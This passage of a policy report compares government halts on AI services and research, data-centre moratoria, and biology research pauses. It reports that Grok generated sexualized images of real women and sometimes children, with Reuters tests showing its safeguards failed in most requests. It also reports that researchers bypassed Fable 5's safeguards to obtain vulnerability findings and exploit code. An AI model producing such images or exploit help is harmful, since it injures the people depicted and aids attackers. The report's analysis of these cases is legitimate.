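DeepSeek only partly obeyed the Italian order. Longo, in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reported that the website and already installed copies of the app still worked. On December 10, 2025, more than ten months after the order, officials from Italy's competition authority (AGCM) messaged the chatbot and got a reply in Italian, which they recorded as evidence in a separate case (AGCM, 2025). ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on hallucinations* states that the service was reinstated after DeepSeek fixed its data protection. But there seems to be no decision lifting the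 order, and in December the competition authority still described the app as removed from Italian stores.

The competition authority's own case went much better. It objected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough about "hallucinations," false statements that chatbots sometimes produce. DeepSeek offered to add permanent warnings in Italian, translate its terms fully into Italian, and work on reducing the errors. The authority accepted the offer on December 16, 2025, and gave the company 90 days to carry it out. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI said the changes to the interface and terms were "relatively easy to implement" but the technical improvements were harder to guarantee, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

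### Why DeepSeek complied in one country and not the other

Market size is a poor explanation for the different outcomes in Italy and South Korea, since Italy has slightly more people and a larger economy. A local office doesn't explain the difference either, because DeepSeek had no office outside China. It hired lawyers in Korea after it had decided to cooperate, and it later had lawyers in the Italian competition case too.

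The two privacy regulators approached DeepSeek differently. The Korean commission spent two weeks asking questions before it proposed a halt, and then named the changes that would satisfy it. The Garante issued its order two days after its first letter. But DeepSeek had denied that EU law applied before the Garante issued the order, so the order can't have caused that denial.

How hard it was to comply probably mattered more. Korea let DeepSeek keep sending data to China if it told users and let them refuse. In Italy, the company would have had to justify its storage of data in China under EU law or move the data elsewhere. It would also have had to accept that EU privacy law applied to its service, which would have exposed it to similar demands in 26 other countries. In June 2025, Berlin's regulator made the same objection to transfers to China.

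The competition case supports this explanation because it involved the same company in the same country. DeepSeek agreed to translate warnings and improve its chatbot for one Italian authority, although it had told another that EU privacy law did not apply to it. But by then the company had had months to learn how to deal with European regulators, so cost may not fully explain the difference.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

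Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Around the new year of 2026, X users began asking it to undress women, and sometimes children, in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in eleven days.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, Malaysia did the same on January 11, and the Philippines followed within a week. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X two notices and complained that the company's replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

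The Philippines and Malaysia restored access to Grok in January, and Indonesia did so on February 1. Philippine officials said that xAI had promised to remove the image-manipulation tools from the version offered there. X sent Indonesia's communications ministry a letter setting out the steps it would take, and the ministry warned that it would block Grok again if X did not keep its commitments. Malaysia said that X had put the required safeguards in place and that officials would continue monitoring.

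The blocks were weak. Internet providers mostly blocked Grok through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers computers can use, so people could get around the block by changing one setting on their phone or using a VPN. Grok also kept answering people on X, which none of the three countries had blocked, and in one reply it described the Malaysian block as lightweight and easy to bypass.

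X would probably have changed Grok even without the blocks, because regulators in much richer markets were asking for the same change. On January 14 the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then Britain's media regulator had opened a formal investigation, and California's attorney general announced another the same day. The blocks may have produced X's additional promises to the Indonesian and Malaysian governments.

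The safeguards were unreliable. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Just after X announced its new limits, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In late January, after the Philippines and Malaysia had restored access, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%). The reporters worked from the United States and Britain, so the test did not measure how Grok behaved in Southeast Asia, where X had promised extra limits. But the results suggest that officials could not take the company's general assurances as proof that its filter worked.

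### Meta's pause on training

Meta's case concerned the training of a model rather than access to a finished one. In spring 2024, the company told Europeans it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts. The campaign group noyb complained to regulators in eleven countries. On June 14, Meta agreed to delay the training at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU.

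Meta kept training AI on other data, and it launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, while the pause was still in force. The pause applied to only one source of data, so it was much narrower than a halt on training.

The Irish regulator used the time to ask the European Data Protection Board how the law applied to AI models in general. The Board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024, which covers three points:

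- A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Regulators must check case by case, and the chance of getting someone's personal data out of the model has to be insignificant.
- A company may be able to rely on "legitimate interest" to train on personal data. Besides outweighing people's rights, the interest must be lawful and specific, and the data must be necessary for it.
- If a company trained a model unlawfully, that can make later use of the model unlawful too, unless the finished model is truly anonymous.

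The Garante left the second point open in OpenAI's case. The Board did not rule on Meta or any other company, so each regulator still had to apply the test. The opinion comes closer to lasting rules than anything else these halts produced. The Meta halt very likely caused it, since Ireland asked for the opinion while deciding what to do about Meta, although other AI companies were raising the same questions.

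In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead with the training. The Irish regulator said in May that the company had improved its notices, made its objection form easier to use, given people more warning, and added filters and measures to remove identifying details. It also required Meta to report that October on how well these changes worked. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training. The court refused on May 23, and Meta started four days later.

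Meta's concessions were modest, because people still had to object if they didn't want the company to use their posts. In Britain, where Meta had paused at about the same time, it announced after three months that it would resume, with a simpler objection form. The longer EU pause led to a common interpretation of the law and some extra safeguards, but it did not change Meta's basic plan.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

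On June 9, 2026, the American company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners, for finding weaknesses in software. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreigner access to either version, including foreign employees in the United States.

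Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to the American order by withdrawing both models worldwide. OpenAI's 2023 block had affected only Italy. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company therefore knew what it had to stop, but not what repairs would get the order lifted.

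The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same, and argued that the work was routine and defensive. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the models it tested, so others can try to repeat the comparison.

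On June 26 the government let certain trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing, so not all of them resulted from the halt.

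The halt ended, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

### A disputed legal basis

The government relied partly on a power to set interim controls on new technologies and partly on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls both main steps novel. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as a controlled technology. It had also said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given the department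 power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the controls within weeks. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

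### The unpublished framework

President Trump had ordered a voluntary framework for new frontier models on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Developers would offer the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order ruled out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." As with the EU's directive on GM crops, the halt can't be why officials started work on the procedure.

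What happened to Anthropic may explain why companies treat the procedure as compulsory. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. The administration cleared a broad release on about July 8. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that after Anthropic's experience no developer could regard such a request as optional. That is plausible, but OpenAI might have agreed under the June 2 order alone, since the government had asked for a short delay and OpenAI had good reason to stay on friendly terms.

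The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August, but it was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

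This procedure is hard to classify as lasting rules because its framework is unpublished. The framework is also described as voluntary, so it binds nobody in law, and a later administration could drop it without a vote. In practice it resembles the EU's de facto moratorium on GM crops in one respect, since a company's product can depend on decisions by officials whose criteria the public cannot check. So far it has been faster, with OpenAI waiting 12 days while some GM applicants waited years.

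### What gives a regulator leverage?

An easy fix seems to help most in ending a suspension. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build its filter, DeepSeek translated documents and added opt-outs, and Meta improved a form. Where a regulator objected to something basic to the service, such as storing data in China, the company did not concede. But regulators may ask for less when they expect a company to refuse larger demands, so quick settlements may reflect modest demands as much as bargaining power. Promises that are easy to make can also be hard to check, as the Korean commission found with the deleted prompts and Reuters found with Grok.

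Market size matters less for a single country than for a group of countries that share one law. Malaysia, with about 35 million people, got assurances from X at roughly the same time as Indonesia, with about 280 million. OpenAI and Meta, however, had to consider the whole EU, which gave the Italian and Irish regulators more influence than their countries' populations would suggest. DeepSeek's reply to Italy suggests that a large shared market can also make a foreign company less willing to admit that the law applies to it.

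A company's local office is useful to a regulator but not essential. The Irish regulator had fined Meta, which runs its European business from Dublin, €1.2 billion in 2023, so Meta had good reason to take a request seriously. When a company has no local office, a regulator can turn to other companies that do. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to block it in Germany. App stores can stop new downloads, but, as in Italy and Korea, this does little to stop people from using a service's website.

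The government of a developer's home country has by far the most power over an AI service. Anthropic thought the American order was a mistake but obeyed it the same day. Users could not get around the order with a VPN because the company had switched off the models themselves, but they could still move to a competitor. Michael Aaron Cody (2026) argued in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the restriction was difficult to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. The government has not said whether that influenced its decision to end the controls. When they ended, Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, raised a related problem: nobody knew how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.

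## What happened when governments paused research itself?

Governments that want to halt a line of research often stop paying for it instead of banning it. The most successful research halt began in 1974, when biologists, without any government's involvement, put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The US guidelines that followed still apply. Later US funding pauses, on fetal tissue transplants and on experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, lasted years longer than officials had suggested. Neither could stop work that the government did not fund.

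| Halt | Who had to stop | Expected end | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Scientists everywhere, voluntarily | After a meeting in early 1975 | 7 months |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, July 1976 | Harvard and MIT | After 3 months | 7 months |
| Fetal tissue transplants, March 1988 | Researchers using federal money | After a panel answered ten questions | 58 months |
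| Bird flu experiments, January 2012 | Flu researchers, voluntarily | After 60 days | 12 months |
| Gain-of-function research, October 2014 | Applicants for new federal money | In less than a year | 38 months |
| Gain-of-function research, May 2025 | Researchers using federal money | After a new policy, due in 120 days | Still in force after 16 months |

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into bacteria, and some feared that the altered bacteria might escape and make people ill. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. It asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment and to think carefully before trying a third. The letter had no legal force, so the moratorium was voluntary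 and not a national ban. That difference matters when people compare the 2023 open letter on AI to it.

Berg's committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines. About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. An NIH committee held its first meeting the day after Asilomar ended and took the scientists' recommendations as its starting point. The guidelines, published in June 1976, assigned each kind of experiment to one of four levels of containment and prohibited a few.

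The link between this halt and the rules is unusually clear, because the people who called for the halt asked for the rules in the same letter. NIH would probably have written some rules eventually, because the public was becoming alarmed. But it would have had less to work from, and many more laboratories would already have been doing the experiments.

Berg later recalled that scientists everywhere had observed the moratorium. He was not a neutral witness, since he had organized it, but no clear breach has come to light. The moratorium was easy to keep, partly because few laboratories had the skills to do the experiments and most depended on public funders, who supported the halt. Britain's Medical Research Council told its own scientists to comply. No company yet had a product at stake. The letter covered only particular experiments, and the scientists had a specific job to finish at a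 meeting only months away. A biologist who waited would therefore lose little and could expect rivals to wait too.

### How the recombinant DNA rules loosened

Scientists followed the guidelines less faithfully than they had the moratorium. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the gene for insulin, used a biological component that NIH had not yet certified. The rules also led some scientists to work abroad. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard took its work on the human insulin gene to Porton Down, a British military research site, because the guidelines required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, which Harvard lacked. The experiment failed. That summer Genentech, a new California company, got bacteria to make human insulin using synthetic DNA, which the strictest requirements did not cover.

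NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. By then, thousands of experiments had produced no known outbreak, and studies suggested that the laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the lab. Rules written under uncertainty should ideally loosen as evidence of safety accumulates, as these did, though the absence of known outbreaks under strict precautions is weaker evidence of what would have happened without them.

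The NIH guidelines "established the biosafety framework for much of today's research enterprise," according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which proposes to replace them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards and cut red tape for low-risk work. Members of Congress introduced several bills in the 1970s to turn the guidelines into law, but none passed. The guidelines remain a condition of NIH awards and apply to the institutions that NIH supports, according to the agency's summary of the proposed changes (NIH, 2026).

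Some scientists thought the pause and the rules that followed had been a mistake. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the dangers as imaginary and the rules as a waste of time. Critics who were more worried about the research objected that scientists had decided how to regulate themselves. The organizers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought that no one had the right to take such a risk, because the organisms could not be recalled.

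In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT for a three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, which it later extended. A board of residents without expertise in the field heard evidence from both sides and recommended letting the work proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines. The council made those rules law in February 1977. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the ordinance also bound private companies. It evidently did not keep them away, since biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge in large numbers, mainly because of the local universities.

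### The bar on fetal tissue transplants

In the 1980s surgeons hoped to treat Parkinson's disease by transplanting tissue from aborted fetuses to replace the brain cells that patients lose. The ten questions behind Robert Windom's funding freeze of March 1988 were mainly about whether the research would encourage abortion.

An expert panel answered them within the year. A large majority judged the research acceptable if doctors kept the decision to have an abortion separate from the decision to donate tissue. Dissenting members argued that the research would make its sponsors complicit in abortion and could persuade some undecided women to have one. In November 1989 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, sided with the dissenters and extended the freeze indefinitely. As in Switzerland after the research program on GM crops, politicians prolonged the halt even though the experts had completed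 the work asked of them.

Congress voted in 1992 to end the moratorium on federal funding for fetal tissue transplant research, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill. President Clinton lifted the moratorium on January 22, 1993, two days after taking office. That June, Congress passed a law setting conditions for the funded research. A woman must consent to the abortion before anyone asks her to donate tissue, and doctors may not change how or when they perform the abortion to obtain the tissue. The law also prohibits selling fetal tissue and letting a donor choose the recipient, even in private work.

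These rules have lasted, but they resulted more from the election than from the halt. The panel had proposed similar safeguards in 1988, and officials could have adopted them then. In 1997 the GAO reviewed the transplant projects NIH was funding and found that they met the federal requirements.

Research had continued without NIH funding. Privately funded teams at the University of Colorado and Yale performed their first transplants before the end of 1988, and a group in Lund, Sweden, had begun the year before. But there were no large controlled trials, which private donors could not easily afford, until NIH funded two after the bar ended. In the first, published in 2001, surgeons gave transplants to half of 40 patients and sham operations to the rest. The transplants produced no significant benefit on the main measure, and some patients developed uncontrollable movements. The second trial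 also failed on its main measure. The bar therefore probably delayed the discovery that the treatment worked much worse than the early operations had suggested, while patients could still have those operations privately.

### The pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research can mean any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, but policymakers mostly worry about experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters of these experiments hope to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered strain could escape and cause a pandemic.

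The dispute became public after two groups adapted a bird flu virus, H5N1, to pass between ferrets through the air. In January 2012, flu researchers themselves declared a 60-day moratorium on H5N1 research. It lasted a year, according to Akst in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

The government's own pause started on October 17, 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) gives those accidents as the reason for reconsidering the research. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Studies of natural strains could continue unless they were likely to have the same result.

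The pause announced by the U.S. Government (2014) applied only to new federal funding. Officials could only "encourage" researchers with existing grants or other funding to pause their work voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt work urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The announcement gives no count of the projects affected. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* puts it at 21. Francis Collins, the NIH director at the time, said the agency had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS, so nearly half resumed before the pause ended. Virologists had complained that the pause was holding up work on MERS, which was killing people in the Middle East and had no approved vaccine or treatment. The exemptions suggest either that officials had made the pause too broad or that the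 exemption process worked as intended.

### Three years of review

The government planned the review in stages:

1. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory body, would draft recommendations.
2. The National Academies would hold a conference to discuss the draft with other scientists.
3. The board would deliver its final recommendations, six months after the pause began.
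4. Officials would take three more months to write and publish a policy, and the pause would end.

The board delivered its recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the pause began. A consulting firm had meanwhile produced a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. The board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finished its framework that December. Writing the policy took another 19 months, more than six times as long as planned.

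The pause ended on December 19, 2017, the day HHS published the framework, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). From then on, an HHS panel had to review any project likely to create or use an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen" before NIH could fund it. The panel considered, among other things, whether the expected benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

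The pause clearly led to this policy, because the government had made adopting one the condition for ending it. The policy took three years to develop, but HHS reviewed only three projects under it in the first five years. NIH staff decided which proposals to send to the panel, and in January 2023 the GAO criticized HHS for not defining what it meant for a dangerous result to be "reasonably anticipated." Few scientists may have proposed such work, or NIH staff may have missed some of it. Outsiders could not tell which, because HHS did not publish the panel's members or its reasoning.

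CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts who had taken part in the discussions welcomed the framework, but some complained that it left important questions open, such as how scientists should publish risky results. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control, thought the experiments had done almost nothing to prepare for pandemics. He and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, objected again in 2019, when Science magazine revealed that HHS had approved two bird flu projects without announcing it. Many virologists thought the added review burdened work that could help with vaccines.

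### The suspension of 2025

The COVID-19 pandemic, and the suspicion that it might have started in a laboratory, made the framework look inadequate to many politicians. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader policy. Universities had prepared for it to start on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump gave officials 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In his order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), Trump accused the previous administration of insufficient oversight and suspended federally funded work on "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was in operation.

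In June 2025 NIH announced that it would end support for gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest. The suspension was broader than the 2014 pause, applying to pathogens in general and to existing grants as well as new ones. NIH also said it would accept no requests for exceptions, which had allowed ten projects to resume under the earlier pause.

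Tuberculosis researchers were among those most affected. Treatment Action Group, a health campaign organization, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards and reported that an NIH official, in a letter to the White House, had flagged 172 other awards for possible suspension. The American Society for Microbiology complained in a letter that NIH had stopped experiments that laboratories had carried out safely for more than 40 years. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so these projects seem very different from work on the pandemic viruses that started the debate, although scientists have good reason to be careful with drug-resistant strains. Both organizations speak for people who want the research to continue.

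NIH's notice on the new policy gives no official total of suspended projects. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the number at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis, which fits Treatment Action Group's count. All 40 were still on hold in September 2026, including some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy is dated July 20, 2026, 441 days after the president's order and more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven kinds of outcome, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit or re-creating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that seeks or achieves one of them, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could seriously harm society. Research that merely could have such an outcome goes to a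 single independent review body, which checks that it is not banned and should answer within 90 days if practicable. Researchers must assess their own proposals first. If they fail to report dangerous work, they can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

The ban on funding is the main difference from 2017, when the most dangerous projects could still go ahead after review. The policy also partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, because the review body must name its members and publish an annual report.

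The suspension continued after the policy was published. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance and another gives them 120, so the deadline would be mid-January 2027 or mid-November 2026, respectively. The government does not seem to have announced that the suspension is over. If it ends in mid-January 2027, it will have lasted more than 20 months.

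In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director stresses that the government has never explicitly prohibited this research before. Lipsitch cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that he thought the resulting policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive," depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy's purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a strategist at the microbiologists' society says the country should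 invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting work that could help treat disease.

Lipsitch's uncertainty is justified, because almost everything depends on how reviewers interpret phrases such as "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences." The policy defines the second phrase, but its examples range from a surge in hospital admissions to trade losses in agriculture. A cautious university may well drop a useful project rather than risk losing federal money for five years, and nobody will have to record that decision.

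### What a funding pause cannot reach

A funding pause works best when the government is the only likely sponsor. Experiments with dangerous viruses need expensive laboratories, and companies have little commercial reason to make a virus more transmissible. The 2014 pause therefore probably stopped most of the American work it targeted. Fetal tissue transplants, like IVF, were different because patients and donors were willing to pay for a possible treatment.

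Even in a field that depends on grants, an institution can use its own money. In 2022 researchers at Boston University reported tests on a hybrid coronavirus. Federal officials learned of the experiments from a published manuscript, and NIH officials said they should have been told about the plan beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the work itself and that the federal framework did not apply. Its own safety committee and the city's public health commission had approved the experiments.

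A pause also depends on officials recognizing which research it covers. In 2016 NIH asked whether a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, fell under the pause. The agency accepted that it did not, on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than the original. American officials therefore relied on a distant laboratory to tell them if this happened. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to report one such result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this, and scientists still disagree about whether the work counted as gain-of-function research. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

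There is little evidence that scientists moved abroad because of the gain-of-function pauses, although nobody appears to have counted those who did. Laboratories in other countries could continue the research throughout with their own governments' money. The US policy of 2026 "encourages global cessation" of the research but can only withhold American funds. It also does not cover purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a country or organization of concern takes part.

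Under the new policy, a university that receives federal money for life sciences must check all of its life sciences research, whoever pays for it, and report potentially dangerous projects to its main federal funder each year. The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would take an act of Congress. For now, it "strongly" encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar controls, and warns that those that don't may find it harder to get grants later. That is a serious concern for a small research institute, but not for a company that never intends to apply for a grant.

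## Where did building go when countries paused new data centres?

When Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, developers built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Johor had about 10 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity at the start of 2021 and 1,110 MW by mid-2026. The pause probably started this boom but explains only part of it, because demand for computing was rising everywhere and Malaysia has cheap power. The Netherlands and Ireland replaced their pauses with lasting rules. In the United States, New York has imposed the only statewide pause so far.

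### Why governments halt data centers

A data centre is a building full of servers that run day and night, so it needs a large, steady supply of electricity and usually water for cooling. A 50 MW data centre can use as much electricity as 22,000 households and as much water as 2,200, according to a Malaysian central bank estimate in AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Data centres create few permanent jobs, an average of 30 to 50 each, according to *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026) by AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies.

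Officials can stop construction by withholding land, planning permission or a grid connection. These measures restrain AI even if they don't mention it, because developers train and run their models on chips in data centres.

A country that stopped all data centre construction could still gain computing power as owners replaced their chips, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The research group Epoch AI tracks a campus in Johor run by the company DayOne. At the end of 2024, its first 50 MW held the equivalent of 34,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or 680 per megawatt. The campus has since grown to 473 MW and the equivalent of 584,000 H100s, or about 1,235 per megawatt.

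### Singapore's unannounced pause

Singapore told the industry about its pause in 2019 but did not announce it publicly. In February 2021 a member of parliament asked whether there was a moratorium, and the trade minister confirmed it. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021) explains that the government had stopped releasing state land for data centres and stopped their development on existing state land. This de facto moratorium relied on the state's power as a landowner.

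The government was worried about the pace of growth. In five years it had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, with a combined capacity of 768 MW, up from 307 MW in the previous five years.

Singapore reviewed its policy during the pause and finished around the start of 2022. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) said the country would be "more selective." That July, the government ended the pause by inviting companies to compete for a limited amount of new capacity. *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022), from IMDA, the agency that regulates digital infrastructure, required a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.3 or lower. This is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so cooling and everything else could use at most 30% as much energy as the computers. Applicants also had to plan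 for cleaner energy and show what else they would bring to Singapore's economy.

| | First call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Winners announced | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |
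| Power usage effectiveness | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |

The second group must also draw at least half their power from green sources. The government will consider whether to hold another call in 18 to 24 months, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026).

The pause clearly led to this system, because the government designed it during the review and used it to restart approvals. It is less clear that the pause improved the technology. In 2024, another member of parliament asked what breakthroughs Singapore's companies and researchers had made during those three years. The Ministry of Communications and Information's reply, *MCI's response to PQ on advancements in Data Centre efficiency* (2024), named none from the period. Instead, it cited the call for applications, a standard for running data centers at higher temperatures,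 and a plan for greener ones.

Singapore still rations new capacity. It awarded 280 MW through the two calls in about four years, or 70 MW a year, less than half the rate before the review. Total capacity still rose from about 1,000 MW in 2021 to more than 1,400 MW by February 2026, according to *MDDI's Response to PQ on Data on Total Number and Load Capacity* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. At most 80 MW of that increase came from the first call. Most of the rest probably came from projects approved before the pause, though the two totals may not count exactly the same things.

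### Johor's growth in megawatts

Reports on Johor often mix data centers that are running with ones that exist only on paper. DC Byte's *Data Centres in Johor* (2024), for example, gives a total of nearly 1,600 MW, up a hundredfold in five years, but most of it was still in development. The capacity in operation was much smaller:

| Date | Capacity in operation in Johor |
|---|---|
| Start of 2021 | 10 MW |
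| 2023 | 94 MW |
| 2024 | 397 MW |
| End of 2025 | About 900 MW |
| Mid-2026 | 1,110 MW |

The 2021 figure comes from w.media's *Johor* and the 2024 figure from AMRO. The other three come from the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield (Yaacob, 2026, *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction*). The figure for the end of 2025 was calculated from growth since then. Consultancies count capacity differently, and in April 2026 another consultancy, JLL, put Johor's completed capacity at 850 MW (Ong, 2026, *Malaysia’s data centre capacity to double to 2,055MW by 2026*).

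Even the capacity of operating data centers overstates how much computing takes place. Choy (2025) reported in *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity* that Malaysian data centers were using less than half the electricity they had declared they would need, and that the country's Energy Commission suspected some applications were speculative.

### How much of Johor's growth came from Singapore?

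Johor would have attracted some of its data-centre investment even without Singapore's moratorium. Malaysia has the lowest average electricity price of Southeast Asia's five main emerging economies, plenty of water and generous tax breaks. It also appeals to both American and Chinese companies as neutral ground. In Retalk Asia (2024), a Cushman & Wakefield executive attributed Malaysia's growth to causes including spillover from Singapore, low costs and fast construction. A Reuters report republished by AsiaOne overstates the moratorium's effect when it describes Johor as the "overwhelming" beneficiary, to the value of $35 billion.

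But cheap power and tax breaks were available elsewhere in Malaysia too. The Klang Valley, the area around Kuala Lumpur, had a data centre industry long before Johor did, yet in 2024 its 37 data centres had only 107 MW of capacity. Johor's 12 had almost four times as much. The obvious difference is that Johor borders Singapore, so its data centres can use Singapore's undersea cables, serve customers there with little delay, and call on its engineers.

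Johor had almost no data centers before 2019, though it was just as close to Singapore, so proximity alone did not start the boom. Regional growth doesn't explain it either. Hjembo (2024), in *Data Center Capacity Growth*, found that capacity in Mumbai, Chennai and two other Indian cities had grown by at least 15% a year since 2020, but that no large market grew nearly as fast as Johor Bahru, the state capital. Johor Bahru's low starting point inflates its percentage growth, but adding hundreds of megawatts in a few years is also fast in absolute terms.

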